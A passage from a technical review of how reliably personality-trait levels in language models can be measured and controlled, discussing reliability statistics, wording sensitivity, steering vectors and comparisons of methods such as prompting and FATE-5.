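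Judge ratings are therefore best treated as ordinal until somebody shows otherwise. A scale from 0 to 100 looks finer than one from 1 to 5, but going from 20 to 40 may not be the same change as going from 60 to 80. Jin and colleagues obtained sycophancy steps that were fairly even in their judge's points. This is useful for hitting a target on that judge's scale, but it is little evidence of how the replies would strike a reader.

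### Tests that would settle it

Equal steps in questionnaire points are easy to test for because the nine-level study used the same 50 biographies at every level. A researcher could subtract each biography's score at level 3 from its score at level 4 and average the 50 differences. If the differences had a standard deviation of 0.3, the 95% confidence interval would extend slightly less than 0.1 points on either side of the average. That would distinguish a step of 0.9 from one of 0.1, but not one of 0.5 from one of 0.4.

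Neighbouring steps share a level, so if level 4 comes out too high by chance, the step from 3 to 4 looks too large and the step from 4 to 5 too small. Recalculating all eight steps many times from random samples of the biographies would account for this. With enough data, even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant, so it would also help to decide beforehand how much unevenness matters. For example, the steps could count as equal if the largest is at most one and a half times the smallest.

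Another test compares a straight line with the best-fitting curve that never falls, such as the isotonic curve Jin and colleagues use for calibration. The curve always fits the same data at least as well as a rising line, because a rising line also never falls. A fair comparison would therefore fit both to half of the biographies and test which better predicts the other half.

Both tests measure spacing only in questionnaire points. One way to investigate spacing in the trait itself is to repeat the measurement with a different inventory. If the levels are evenly spaced in the trait, and both inventories measure it on an interval scale, the steps should be even on both. More generally, a step twice as large as another on one inventory should be twice as large on the other.

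Serapio-García and colleagues measured the nine levels only with the IPIP-NEO. They also gave the models a second inventory, the BFI, without setting any trait levels, and in GPT-4o the matching scores had an average correlation of 0.90. That correlation doesn't show that the two inventories space people alike. They also found that as models got larger, BFI scores drifted towards socially desirable answers while IPIP-NEO scores stayed more stable, which suggests that the two scales don't correspond neatly. Equal spacing on a second inventory would also prove little for a method like *FATE-5*, because its training rule builds in equal steps on any five-point questionnaire.

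The most direct approach is to ask people to compare replies. Comparisons are more consistent than ratings, because one person may rate a reply 7.9 and another 6.2, and the same person may give it a different number next week. For *Word Affect Intensities* (2017), Saif Mohammad showed people four words at a time and asked which expressed the most and the least of an emotion. A word's score is the share of times people chose it as the most intense minus the share they chose it as the least. When he split the answers into two random halves, the scores from the two halves correlated at about 0.91.

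Asking people which reply in a set shows a trait most and which shows it least reveals how far apart two replies are only if people sometimes confuse them. Suppose everyone agrees on the order of nine replies, one from each level, and every possible set of four appears equally often. The scores are then always −1, −0.63, −0.36, −0.16, 0, 0.16, 0.36, 0.63 and 1, whether the levels are evenly spaced or bunched together at one end. Elo ratings have a similar weakness, because a reply that wins every comparison could be slightly or enormously stronger than its rivals.

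People would need to compare the differences between levels directly, for example by reading replies from levels 2 and 3 next to replies from levels 7 and 8 and saying which pair is further apart. This has worked in research on perception. Hagerty and Birnbaum (1978) assumed only that ratings rise with the sensation, not that they rise evenly. They found that a single set of values could account for the rank orders from six tasks if people were judging differences between the values, but not if people judged ratios when asked for ratios.

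Nobody appears to have tried this on personality levels. Readers' judgements could be checked for consistency. If the step from level 2 to 3 seems larger than the step from 6 to 7, and the step from 3 to 4 seems larger than the step from 7 to 8, then the distance from 2 to 4 should seem larger than the distance from 6 to 8. If judgements regularly broke this rule, readers would have no consistent sense of distance between the levels, and it would make no sense to claim that the levels are equally spaced.

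## How reliable the measurements are

If rewording the instructions moves a character's trait score by half a point, a researcher can't tell whether a requested change of half a point worked. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between respondents:

$$R = \frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_T^2 + \sigma_E^2}$$

Here $\sigma_T^2$ is the variance of the respondents' true scores, and $\sigma_E^2$ is the variance of the errors. A respondent's true score is the average it would get over infinitely many measurements. If the two variances are 0.8 and 0.2, the reliability is 0.80.

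What counts as error depends on what the researcher varies, which may be the items, the run, the wording, the rater or the model version. A model's scores can be very consistent across one of these and inconsistent across another. Reliability also depends on the respondents, because the same amount of error gives a higher reliability when they differ more from one another.

### Consistency between items

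Cronbach's alpha, the usual measure of internal consistency, compares the variance of the total score with the variances of the separate items:

$$\alpha = \frac{k}{k-1}\left(1 - \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sigma_i^2}{\sigma_X^2}\right)$$

Here $k$ is the number of items in the scale, $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of item $i$ across respondents, and $\sigma_X^2$ is the variance of the total. Four items with a variance of 1 each and correlations of 0.5 give a total variance of 10, so alpha is $\frac{4}{3}(1 - \frac{4}{10}) = 0.80$. If the same items are uncorrelated, the total variance is 4 and alpha is 0. If some items are negatively correlated with others, the total variance can fall below 4, and a total variance of 3 gives an alpha of −0.44.

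Alpha is undefined for a model that always gets the same prompt and always gives its most probable answer, because the model is then a single respondent and every variance is zero. Serapio-García and colleagues therefore varied the biographies and the wording to create their 1,250 simulated profiles. They used the same profiles for every item and questionnaire, so they could correlate the answers as if each profile were a person. Most of the biographies concern hobbies, jobs and food, though a few mention personality ("I'm usually very shy"). Even with these profiles, Flan-PaLMChilla 62B gave the same answer to two of the items under all 1,250 prompts, and the researchers had to drop those items.

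The table shows alpha for the least and most consistent trait in some of the models tested. The last column measures convergent validity as the average correlation between a trait's scores on the IPIP-NEO and on the BFI.

| Model | Instruction-tuned | Alpha | Correlation with BFI |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 62B | no | −0.55 to 0.67 | 0.05 |
| Flan-PaLM 62B | yes | 0.84 to 0.96 | 0.87 |
| Flan-PaLMChilla 62B | yes | 0.90 to 0.96 | 0.87 |
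| Llama 2 70B | no | −0.63 to 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | yes | 0.81 to 0.93 | 0.80 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | yes | 0.29 to 0.53 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o | yes | 0.95 to 0.97 | 0.90 |

Instruction tuning makes the measurements more reliable. Serapio-García and colleagues describe the reliability of the two tuned 62B models as in the mid to high 0.90s. That is right on average, but Flan-PaLM's alpha for openness was only 0.84. Tuning isn't always enough to make the measurements reliable, as Mistral 7B Instruct shows.

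They also calculated McDonald's omega, which doesn't assume that every item reflects the trait equally well. Its usual formula is

$$\omega = \frac{\left(\sum \lambda_i\right)^2}{\left(\sum \lambda_i\right)^2 + \sum \theta_i}$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the item's loading on the common factor and $\theta_i$ is the variance that the factor leaves unexplained. Four items with loadings of 0.7 and unexplained variances of 0.51 have an omega of 0.79.

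PaLM 62B had an omega of about 1.00 on every trait, including conscientiousness, for which alpha was −0.55. A model could produce this combination by giving the same answer to all 60 items of a trait, ignoring their content and changing the answer only between prompts. The raw answers to any two items would then correlate perfectly, but reverse scoring would make some of those correlations negative. With 33 ordinary items and 27 reversed ones, alpha would be −0.68, and with 36 and 24 it would be 0.59. Common software for omega flips items that correlate negatively with the rest before calculating it, which would hide the problem. Serapio-García and colleagues don't offer this explanation, but it fits the numbers and supports their decision to require at least 0.70 on several coefficients at once.

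Long questionnaires make alpha look better. If all the items have equal variances and an average correlation of $\bar r$, then

$$\alpha = \frac{k\bar r}{1+(k-1)\bar r}$$

With 60 items, an alpha of 0.97 requires an average correlation between items of only 0.35, and Flan-PaLM 62B's alpha of 0.84 for openness requires only 0.08. A four-item scale with an average correlation of 0.35 would have an alpha of 0.68. GPT-4o's excellent alphas therefore show that a 60-item average is consistent, but any single item may still be a poor guide to the trait.

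The 1,250 profiles also mix variation due to biographies with variation due to wording. If one phrasing of the response scale makes a model describe itself as more sociable on every item, alpha counts the shift as a real difference between respondents, although the biography is the same. Splitting the variance into these two parts would solve this, and the scores needed for it are public.

High alphas also don't show that a model distinguishes the five traits. In GPT-4o, the average correlation between different traits on the two inventories was 0.42, ignoring sign, which is substantial though well below the 0.90 for matching traits. The figures for GPT-3.5 Turbo were 0.55 for different traits and 0.84 for matching ones, and for Flan-PaLM 8B they were 0.46 and 0.69. These two models also had the narrowest ranges in the earlier comparison of prompts that set all five traits at once, perhaps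 because they tend to treat good qualities as going together. In an exploratory factor analysis, more than 72% of the items loaded on the expected trait in GPT-4o and Flan-PaLM 540B, but less than 45% did in Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, even though its alpha for extraversion was 0.91.

### Repeating the test

The simplest check on a measurement is to do it again. For a language model, the result depends heavily on the temperature.

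Temperature zero can make a model's answers look more reliable than they are. Suppose a model gives the answer 3 a probability of 34% and the answers 2 and 4 a probability of 33% each. At temperature zero, it always gives the most probable answer, 3, and so looks perfectly reliable. At temperature 1, the same probabilities produce answers with a standard deviation of 0.81. A slight change to the prompt could make 2 or 4 the most probable answer, and at temperature zero the model would then give that answer every time.

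Sampling noise matters less for a long inventory. If the errors are independent, averaging 60 such items reduces the standard deviation from 0.81 to about 0.10. A researcher with access to the probabilities can remove the noise by calculating the expected answer, which is 3.00 in this example.

Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *PTCBENCH*, measured agreement between repeated runs of a 60-item inventory with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC):

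$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma_{target}^2}{\sigma_{target}^2 + \sigma_{rater}^2 + \sigma_{error}^2}$$

The targets are the things being measured, and each run counts as a rater. The temperature was 0.2, but the program shuffled the answer options in each run, so the coefficient reflects sensitivity to their order as well as random sampling. "Situated" prompts describe the model as being at a particular place and going through an event such as a divorce.

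| System | One run | Average of runs | One run, situated | Average, situated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.67 | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| AutoGen | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| CAMEL | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.65 | 0.90 |

AutoGen and CAMEL are agent frameworks, programs that run a model in a loop with its own instructions, and both used GPT-4o-mini here.

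GPT-4o-mini's reliability is moderate for a single run and excellent for an average, by the usual thresholds. The Spearman–Brown formula links the two. If one run has reliability $R_1$, the average of $k$ runs has

$$R_k = \frac{kR_1}{1+(k-1)R_1}$$

The main text of *PTCBENCH* refers to five trials, but an appendix refers to three. With five runs, 0.67 becomes $3.35/3.68 = 0.91$, which matches the table. With three, it becomes only 0.86. All five baseline results fit five runs. The situated results don't fit any single number of runs. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini match three, Claude matches four, and CAMEL matches five.

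The coefficients may also be somewhat too high. Yu and colleagues accepted a score only if the averaged ICC was above 0.8, and automatically repeated trials that fell short. Discarding the least consistent trials raises the reliability of those that remain, and a user who runs the test only once doesn't get this filtering.

Reliability for a single run fell in every system under situated prompts, most in Gemini and CAMEL. This is a little surprising, because these prompts also gave the model its earlier trait scores and some of its earlier answers, which should have made it more consistent.

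The ICC doesn't measure whether a score stays the same when the situation changes. AutoGen had the highest situated reliability, but its conscientiousness score dropped by almost 20 points in several locations, on a scale from 12 to 60. The lower scores were themselves consistent. Someone who calibrates a character in a neutral prompt and then uses it in a workplace simulation needs to measure its traits again in the simulation.

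Milano and Marocco isolated sampling noise by giving 500 of their synthetic respondents the same short questionnaires twice at temperature 1, keeping each respondent's trait values fixed. The two sets of trait scores correlated at an average of 0.63 on one inventory and 0.69 on the other. Llama's correlations ranged from 0.51 for openness and conscientiousness to 0.85 for neuroticism.

These values resemble human test–retest correlations, but Milano and Marocco rightly don't call them that. People who retake a test after a month have new moods and experiences, while only the random draw changes between runs for the synthetic respondents. The scales had just four or five items, so little of the noise averaged out. By the Spearman–Brown formula, a four-item scale with a stability of 0.63 would reach about 0.81 with ten items and 0.96 with 60.

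The models' alphas averaged 0.54 to 0.65, compared with 0.69 to 0.73 for people who answered the same items. Stability was often higher than alpha. Qwen's openness scores, for instance, had a stability of 0.52 and an alpha of 0.35. A respondent's other four traits also affect the answers to openness items. These effects recur when the test is repeated, which raises stability without making the items agree with each other.

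### Changing the order and the wording

*Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements* (Tosato, Helbling and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of this kind, collected more than two million answers, mostly from 25 open-weight models with 1 billion to 685 billion parameters. The models answered the Big Five Inventory and a questionnaire on dark traits, one question after another in a single conversation. The researchers tried 250 random orders of the questions and 100 paraphrases of each question. Most of the tests used temperature zero, so the variation in answers came from changes to the test.

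Answers varied less in larger models, but even in models with over 400 billion parameters, their standard deviations were above 0.3 on the five-point scale. In the four models with at least 50 billion parameters, paraphrasing the questions caused significantly more variation than reordering alone. Rewriting the questions to suit a language model ("Focuses on negative aspects" instead of "Is depressed, blue") left the answers equally variable, so the instability doesn't come only from asking software about human feelings.

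Tosato and colleagues conclude that current models may lack "the architectural foundations for genuine behavioral consistency", which goes further than their evidence. The standard deviation of 0.3 applies to answers to single questions. The Big Five Inventory measures extraversion with eight items, so if the errors were independent, the standard deviation of the trait score would be about 0.11. If a new order or wording shifted all eight answers in the same direction, it would stay at 0.3. Which value is closer to the truth depends on how correlated the errors are, and this correlation matters more for graded control than the variability of single answers. People also change some of their answers when they retake a questionnaire.

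Reasoning made the answers more variable, even in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1. In several model families, it made the models more confident in each answer but less consistent between runs, probably because the reasoning commits a model to one answer and differs from run to run. These tests used a temperature of 0.6 because reasoning models do poorly at zero. Most leading models now reason before they answer, so older results from models that answered immediately may overstate how repeatable a new model's scores will be.

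Keeping earlier questions in the conversation made large models more consistent and small ones much less so. *CAPE*, by Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues, also found that conversation history increased consistency in tests of seven models. This consistency can be misleading because a model that sees its previous answers can stick to them. Asking each question in a new conversation avoids this problem and removes order effects.

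Other studies report different results for different kinds of consistency. *A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025) found that models' scores varied much more than people's when the test was repeated or the items were rephrased. *Humanizing LLMs* (2025), a survey, cites work in which GPT-3.5 and the small model Alpaca-7B were almost as consistent as people across the items of a single test.

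### Raters and model versions

Two judges can score the same free-text reply differently, and a correlation measures only part of their agreement. If one judge gives a set of replies 20, 40 and 60 and another gives them 50, 70 and 90, the correlation is exactly 1, but a setting calibrated with the first judge will miss its target by 30 points according to the second. An absolute-agreement ICC penalises this difference. Contreras found a correlation of 0.51 between human raters and model judges, which could hide large differences of this kind as well as disagreements about order.

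Observer ratings and questionnaire scores can also differ on whether a trait level lasts. *Stable Personas* (2026) tested personas of high, moderate and low intensity in long conversations. Between the sixth and eighteenth turns, self-reported scores rose by an average of 0.20 points for high-intensity personas and 0.18 points for low-intensity ones, and did not change on average for moderate ones. Observer ratings changed differently, as the table of average changes shows.

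| How the prompt described the persona | High | Moderate | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | −4.0 | −2.7 | +0.3 |
| Paraphrased text | −3.7 | −3.3 | +0.2 |
| Scale | −2.7 | −1.3 | +0.1 |

Low-intensity personas began close to zero and had little room to fall, so the three levels moved closer together during the conversation. A questionnaire at the end would not have revealed this, because a model's answers may still match the level in its prompt after its writing no longer does.

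Stability across model versions gets the least attention, although developers replace models every few months. A correlation between the old and new versions' scores would again miss a uniform shift. In the Flan-PaLM family, the median BFI agreeableness score under the same set of prompts rose from 3.33 in the 8B model to 3.67 in the 62B and 3.89 in the 540B. This 0.56-point increase is larger than GPT-4o's average step between neighbouring levels of extraversion. IPIP-NEO scores drifted less. These models differ in size rather than release date, but a company that changes the model behind its product could see shifts just as large. It could detect them by running a fixed set of prompts on every new version before reusing old settings.

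### Forced choice instead of ratings

Okada, Furukawa and Bunji used a forced-choice test to reduce flattering answers. The respondent chooses which of two statements describes it better, which also stops a model from agreeing with everything.

But it has its own measurement problem. In the simplest version, each choice gives one point to one of the five traits, so everyone's points add up to the same total. The variance of that total is zero. If the five trait scores have equal variances $v$ and an average covariance $c$, then

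$$0 = 5v + 20c, \qquad \frac{c}{v} = -\frac{1}{4}$$

A character who is high on all five traits gets the same total as one who is low on all five, and the test can't tell them apart. The scoring also forces the average correlation between traits to be −0.25, whatever the respondents are like. Anyone who sets all five traits and checks them this way will find errors caused by the scoring.

Forced-choice pairs give more information if the model is asked how much better one statement fits, not only which one. A statistical model of the choices can then recover separate trait levels if the pairs are varied enough, for example if some combine an ordinary statement with a reversed one. Ordinary alpha isn't suitable for these scores, so their reliability has to be estimated from the statistical model. Pairing 60 statements also gives 30 answers instead of 60, so the test may need to be longer to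 distinguish trait levels as finely. For fine control of one trait, balanced rating items with fixed wording are probably better. Forced choice is more useful when a model has a reason to look good.

### Scoring the activations

*Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* tries to avoid sensitivity to wording by reading the trait score from the model's activations. Its method, Persona-Vector Neutrality Interpolation (PVNI), starts from a steering vector for the trait. A model judge scores the replies to the encouraging and discouraging prompts behind the vector from 0 to 100, which gives a high anchor $s_{pos}$ and a low anchor $s_{neg}$. The method then records activations under a neutral prompt and calculates how far along the vector they lie:

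$$c = \frac{\langle v_n, v_p\rangle}{\langle v_p, v_p\rangle}, \qquad \hat s = s_{neg} + c\,(s_{pos} - s_{neg})$$

Here both vectors start at the discouraged average, with $v_p$ ending at the encouraged average and $v_n$ at the neutral one. The angle brackets mean multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. If $v_p = (4, 2)$ and $v_n = (1, 1.5)$, then $c = 7/20 = 0.35$. With anchors of 10 and 90, the trait score is $10 + 0.35 \times 80 = 38$.

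The researchers compared PVNI with two questionnaires and with a judge's ratings of open-ended answers, using ten sets of prompts for each method. The table gives the average extraversion score and, in brackets, its standard deviation when the questions changed.

| Method | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| 50-item questionnaire | 47.5 (10.5) | 57.5 (9.8) |
| 120-item questionnaire | 66.7 (12.8) | 74.0 (7.1) |
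| Judge's ratings | 58.8 (15.3) | 39.3 (4.4) |
| PVNI | 42.9 (2.5) | 51.0 (1.3) |

PVNI is by far the most stable method here. Its advantage is smaller for some other traits and almost disappears for agreeableness in Qwen, where its standard deviation is 0.68 and the judge's is 0.69. A method that always returned 50 would have a standard deviation of zero, so stability alone isn't enough, but PVNI also separates the two models well. Their extraversion scores differ by about four standard deviations, compared with one on the 50-item questionnaire.

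The accuracy of the scores is less clear. The four methods give Qwen extraversion scores from 43 to 67, and their results differ on which model is more extraverted. PVNI still relies on a judge for its anchors, and it assumes that the neutral activations lie roughly on the line between the two extremes. Like steering, it needs access to the model's internals.

To check graded control, a researcher could replace the neutral prompt with one that requests "a bit" or "very" and see whether $c$ rises in even steps. The same check would be circular for a steered model, because adding $\alpha v_p$ to the activations increases $c$ by exactly $\alpha$ at that layer, apart from a rule that keeps $c$ between 0 and 1. The score would rise in step with $\alpha$ even if the text didn't change.

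### When the prompt dictates the answers

Very high reliability sometimes shows only that the prompt determined the answers. *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026) gave models descriptions of patients and had them fill in a standard symptom questionnaire 50 times in separate conversations. For 30% of the combinations of item and condition, the answer was identical in all 50 runs. In five of the six models, the standard deviation was only 2% to 4% of the mean. But the scores were higher than the published values for the same cases. Repeating the test only reproduced the models' fixed picture of such a patient.

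Personas can inflate alpha in a similar way. If a model's answers to 60 items are independent noise with a variance of 1, alpha is 0. Suppose that telling half of the simulated respondents they are extraverted and the other half they are introverted moves their average answers to 4 and 2. This adds a shared variance of 1 to every item, so the items correlate at 0.5 and alpha rises to 0.98, even though the noise hasn't changed.

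This is partly good news for someone who wants to control a persona, because the prompt is supposed to determine the answers. But the 0.98 describes how well the test separates two very different groups. It isn't evidence that the model has a trait of its own, or that the test could separate two similar personas.

### Telling two nearby levels apart

The standard error of measurement converts a reliability into points on the scale:

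$$\text{SEM} = \sigma_X\sqrt{1-R}$$

Here $\sigma_X$ is the standard deviation of the observed scores in the group used to estimate the reliability. Both scores in a comparison contain error, so their difference has to exceed about $1.96 \times \sqrt{2} = 2.77$ times the SEM to be statistically significant at the usual 95% confidence level. The table gives this minimum difference, in points on a five-point scale, for a group whose scores are fairly close together and for one whose scores cover most of the scale.

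| Reliability | Standard deviation 0.5 | Standard deviation 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | 0.80 | 2.23 |
| 0.91 | 0.42 | 1.16 |
| 0.97 | 0.24 | 0.67 |

GPT-4o's average step in extraversion was about half a point. A reliability of 0.97 is more than enough to detect that step if the reliability was calculated from a group with a standard deviation of 0.5, but not enough if it was calculated from a mixture of extreme introverts and extraverts. Readers can't tell which applies when a paper reports alpha without the spread of scores.

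*PTCBENCH* provides a more direct check by reporting the mean and standard deviation of GPT-4o-mini's scores at three requested levels. For agreeableness, these were 25.7 (3.5) at the low level, 42.0 (5.5) at the medium level and 51.1 (5.2) at the high level. If the scores are roughly bell-shaped, a character set to medium agreeableness will outscore one set to high about 12% of the time. The extraversion levels overlap much less, at 20.9 (5.1), 34.9 (4.5) and 52.5 (2.7).

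Nine levels spread evenly over the same range of agreeableness would be only 3.2 points apart. With a standard deviation of about 5, single measurements would put two neighbouring characters in the wrong order roughly a third of the time. With around 20 measurements at each level, the expected gap would exceed the margin of error, but a test would still detect it only about half the time.

Extra measurements reduce error only if the cause of the error varies between them. Yu and colleagues attribute the spread to repeated runs, but their 243 preset profiles also combine each agreeableness level with different levels of the other traits. Those traits may therefore cause some of the spread, and more runs of one profile wouldn't reduce that part.

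Wording creates the same problem. With $m$ wordings and $n$ runs of each, the standard error of an average score is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_w^2}{m} + \frac{\sigma_r^2}{mn}}$$

where $\sigma_w$ is the standard deviation between wordings and $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation between runs. If these are 0.3 and 0.1 points, 100 runs of one wording give a standard error of 0.30. Twenty runs of each of five wordings cost the same and reduce it to 0.13.

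## Whether the level shows in behaviour, and what control costs

Someone who sets a character to "very talkative" wants talkative writing, and usually wants everything else about the model to stay the same. Researchers can't confirm either with a questionnaire, so they have to look at what the model writes and decides at each level, and at whether its fluency, accuracy or other traits change.

### Levels in social media posts

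Serapio-García and colleagues provide the most encouraging evidence. They gave the largest model in each of four families the same 2,250 nine-level prompts as before, but asked for social media posts instead of questionnaire answers. They then rated the posts with Apply Magic Sauce, a tool that estimates personality from text. The table gives the rank correlation between the requested level and the rating.

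| Model | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Conscientiousness | Neuroticism | Openness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-PaLM 540B | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.47 |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| GPT-4o | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.82 |

The levels show clearly, except for Flan-PaLM's openness. When Flan-PaLM was prompted for extremely high neuroticism, its most frequent words included "hate", "depressed" and "nervous". Prompts for extremely low openness produced posts with conservative political opinions, presumably because the adjectives for low openness include "socially conservative".

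Serapio-García and colleagues give more weight to the correlation between questionnaire scores and text ratings, which averaged 0.67, compared with 0.38 in earlier research on people. They conclude that a model's questionnaire scores accurately predict how it will write.

But the same prompts produced both scores, and that alone could create a correlation this high. If the requested level correlated at 0.95 with the questionnaire score and at 0.80 with the text rating, and the two scores had nothing else in common, they would still correlate at $0.95 \times 0.80 = 0.76$. This is only a rough benchmark for the 0.67, which apparently pools all 2,250 prompts, including the four fifths that don't mention the trait in question. A better test would compare the 50 biographies at a single level. If the ones with higher extraversion scores also led to more extraverted posts, the questionnaire would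 add something to what we already know from the prompt.

The comparison with people is also uneven. Nobody told the human volunteers to be extremely anything, so their traits varied less, and a narrow range lowers a correlation. If the spread of a group's traits grows by a factor $u$ while the noise in their posts stays the same, a correlation $r$ becomes

$$r' = \frac{ur}{\sqrt{1+(u^2-1)r^2}}$$

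Doubling the spread would raise the human figure from 0.38 to about 0.63.

In graded control, the prompt is supposed to determine both scores, so the shared prompt is not a flaw and the correlations in the table are the relevant ones. They are good, but they cover short posts rather than conversations and don't show how far apart neighbouring levels are.

### Dividing money and choosing moves

*The Personality Illusion* found that persona prompts changed models' self-reports much more than their behaviour. Yeh and colleagues had more success changing decisions in the dictator game, in which the player divides $100 between themselves and a coworker. They took the traits from HEXACO, a six-trait model of personality that adds honesty-humility to traits resembling the Big Five.

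The linear correlation between the interpolation setting $\lambda$ and the amount given away was 0.74 for honesty-humility, 0.49 for agreeableness and −0.03 for emotionality. Studies of people find the same order. The emotionality result is a useful control because it shows that strong interpolation alone doesn't change the amount given away.

The honesty-humility result is less impressive than it looks, because the high prompt includes the line "You never take advantage of others for their personal gain", which comes close to telling the model how to divide the money. The agreeableness prompts are a better test because they describe things like having a short temper.

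The experiment also contains no intermediate levels. Yeh and colleagues used $\lambda$ values from −30 to 30 in steps of 10. By their formula, only values from −1 to 0 cover the range between the two prompts. The 0 setting is the high prompt itself, and the other six exaggerate one end or the other. So the experiment shows that a trait can change a decision, but not that a moderate level of honesty leads to a moderately generous offer.

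They also tried Pandemic, a board game in which players cooperate to stop outbreaks of disease. One prompt stressed tactics and the other stressed social relations. A threat report and a fellow player then recommended different moves. As $\lambda$ moved towards the tactical prompt, the model followed the fellow player's suggestion less often (correlation of −0.82). This tests how the model weighs information more than it tests a personality trait.

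Yeh and colleagues tried to match one real player's moves over 25 turns, with poor results. They measured the fit by perplexity, which here is roughly the number of equally likely moves the model is choosing between. With five candidate moves, the best setting reached 4.84, compared with 5.00 for both the same model without interpolation and picking at random.

### Five methods in conversation

The broadest comparison is in *FATE-5*, which tests five methods on the same three models (Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B and OLMo 2 13B):

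- prompting, with the numerical prompts of Big5-Scaler
- steering vectors for all five traits
- PsychAdapter, a trained network that turns a profile into vectors and adds them to the model's middle layers
- DPG, a trained network that turns a profile into an adapter
- FATE-5's own soft prompts

Each method produced 100 dialogues per model. In each dialogue, two characters with random profiles talked for ten turns about a topic meant to bring out one trait, such as a stressful deadline for neuroticism. Three model judges (GPT-5-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash) decided which character showed more of the trait and rated the dialogue's naturalness from 1 to 5, which the researchers rescaled to 0–100. For Llama, 59 people did the same with a sample of the dialogues. Each cell gives trait accuracy in per cent, then naturalness.

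| Model and raters | Prompting | Steering | PsychAdapter | DPG | FATE-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, judges | 63.7 / 39.4 | 77.3 / 2.6 | 77.0 / 14.7 | 66.7 / 33.8 | 75.3 / 43.0 |
| Gemma, judges | 65.3 / 54.1 | 74.3 / 7.9 | 78.7 / 28.2 | 63.0 / 34.8 | 76.3 / 39.1 |
| OLMo, judges | 51.3 / 39.8 | 80.3 / 21.6 | 69.7 / 21.0 | 69.7 / 26.9 | 72.7 / 45.4 |
| Llama, people | 73.3 / 74.4 | 78.5 / 20.2 | 71.2 / 53.6 | 69.9 / 66.2 | 78.7 / 67.8 |

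Guessing would give a trait accuracy of 50%. With 100 dialogues, the margin of error on a figure near 75% is eight or nine points, so the three best methods on Llama are effectively tied. FATE-5 has the best combination of accuracy and naturalness on Llama and OLMo. On Gemma, prompting is less accurate but clearly more natural.

Trait accuracy tests only which of two characters ranks higher on a trait. If the profiles were spread evenly over the scale, about one pair in ten would differ by less than five points on that trait, and even a careful reader would often put such a pair in the wrong order. Most other pairs differ by much more, so a method can score well without getting any particular level right.

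The human results call for caution because there were only ten dialogues per method. Each dialogue got about 20 ratings, and the average ratings were reliable (0.90 for the trait and 0.94 for naturalness). But a single dialogue could lower a method's accuracy by up to ten points, so the difference between 78.7 and 73.3 means little. The gap in naturalness between steering and the other methods is far larger.

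People also found the dialogues much more natural than the judges did. They rated prompting 74.4 for naturalness over the 50 dialogues, while the judges rated it 39.4 on the larger set. Because the two sets of ratings correlated at 0.84 over the 50 dialogues, the judges' ratings show reasonably well which method sounds more natural, though they are unreliable for predicting whether users would find it acceptable.

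### Where questionnaires and conversations disagree

The same study tested every method on two inventories not used in training, the ten-item TIPI and the BFI-2. The researchers measured the correlations by moving one trait from 0 to 100 while keeping the others at 50. They asked for answers both as a single digit and in a conversational phrasing. They measured the error on 25 random profiles, for which always answering 50 would give an error of about 28.9. These are the results for Llama.

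| Method | Correlation, single digit | Correlation, conversational | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.78 | 0.93 | 20.7 |
| Steering | 0.15 | 0.45 | 28.8 |
| PsychAdapter | −0.10 | 0.67 | 28.8 |
| DPG | 0.20 | 0.74 | 28.5 |
| FATE-5 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 10.5 |

When judges rated the Llama dialogues, steering had the highest trait accuracy of any method, at 77.3%. On the questionnaires, however, it barely followed the request, and its error was the same as a constant answer would give. On all three models, prompting had the lowest questionnaire error of the four rival methods but the lowest or second-lowest accuracy in dialogue. The choice between prompting and steering therefore depends on which test is used.

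One likely reason is that a prompt such as "Your extraversion score is 70 out of 100" contains a number that the model can convert into an answer. A steering vector only makes outgoing words more probable, which doesn't favour the digit 4 over the digit 2. This would fit with steering having done better when the model could answer conversationally.

The tests also use different criteria, since the more exaggerated character wins in a dialogue, while a low error requires the right amount of the trait. In this study, the steering coefficient ran from $-c$ to $c$ as the requested level went from 0 to 100, and it was not calibrated against trait scores. Calibration might help on Gemma and OLMo, where the conversational correlations for steering were 0.74 and 0.78, but it could help little where the correlation was 0.15.

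The right test depends on the purpose. A company building an assistant should trust the dialogues, because its users will talk with the assistant. A researcher simulating survey respondents needs good questionnaire answers, and could reasonably prefer prompting to steering based on these results.

### What the questionnaire training contributes

FATE-5 easily outperforms PsychAdapter and DPG on the questionnaires, but all three were trained on the same dialogues and only FATE-5 was also trained on questionnaires. That training didn't include the test inventories, although it did include the BFI, and one of the test inventories, the BFI-2, is a revision of it. To show that soft prompts are the better way to encode a profile, the researchers would have to give the other two methods the same questionnaire training.

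They did remove parts of their own method, on Llama, and scored the resulting dialogues with the same judges.

| Version | Trait accuracy | Naturalness |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 75.3 | 43.0 |
| Without questionnaire training | 51.3 | 34.2 |
| Without naturalness training | 71.3 | 37.5 |
| Profile errors count double in naturalness training | 78.7 | 32.5 |
| Numbers and words in a prompt, no training | 69.0 | 46.2 |
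| Same prompt, with naturalness training | 60.0 | 48.8 |

FATE-5 needs questionnaire training to beat chance, but PsychAdapter reached 77.0% and DPG 66.7% without it. Soft prompts therefore seem to be worse than either method at learning personality from dialogue. The questionnaire training makes up the difference, and it might improve PsychAdapter and DPG too.

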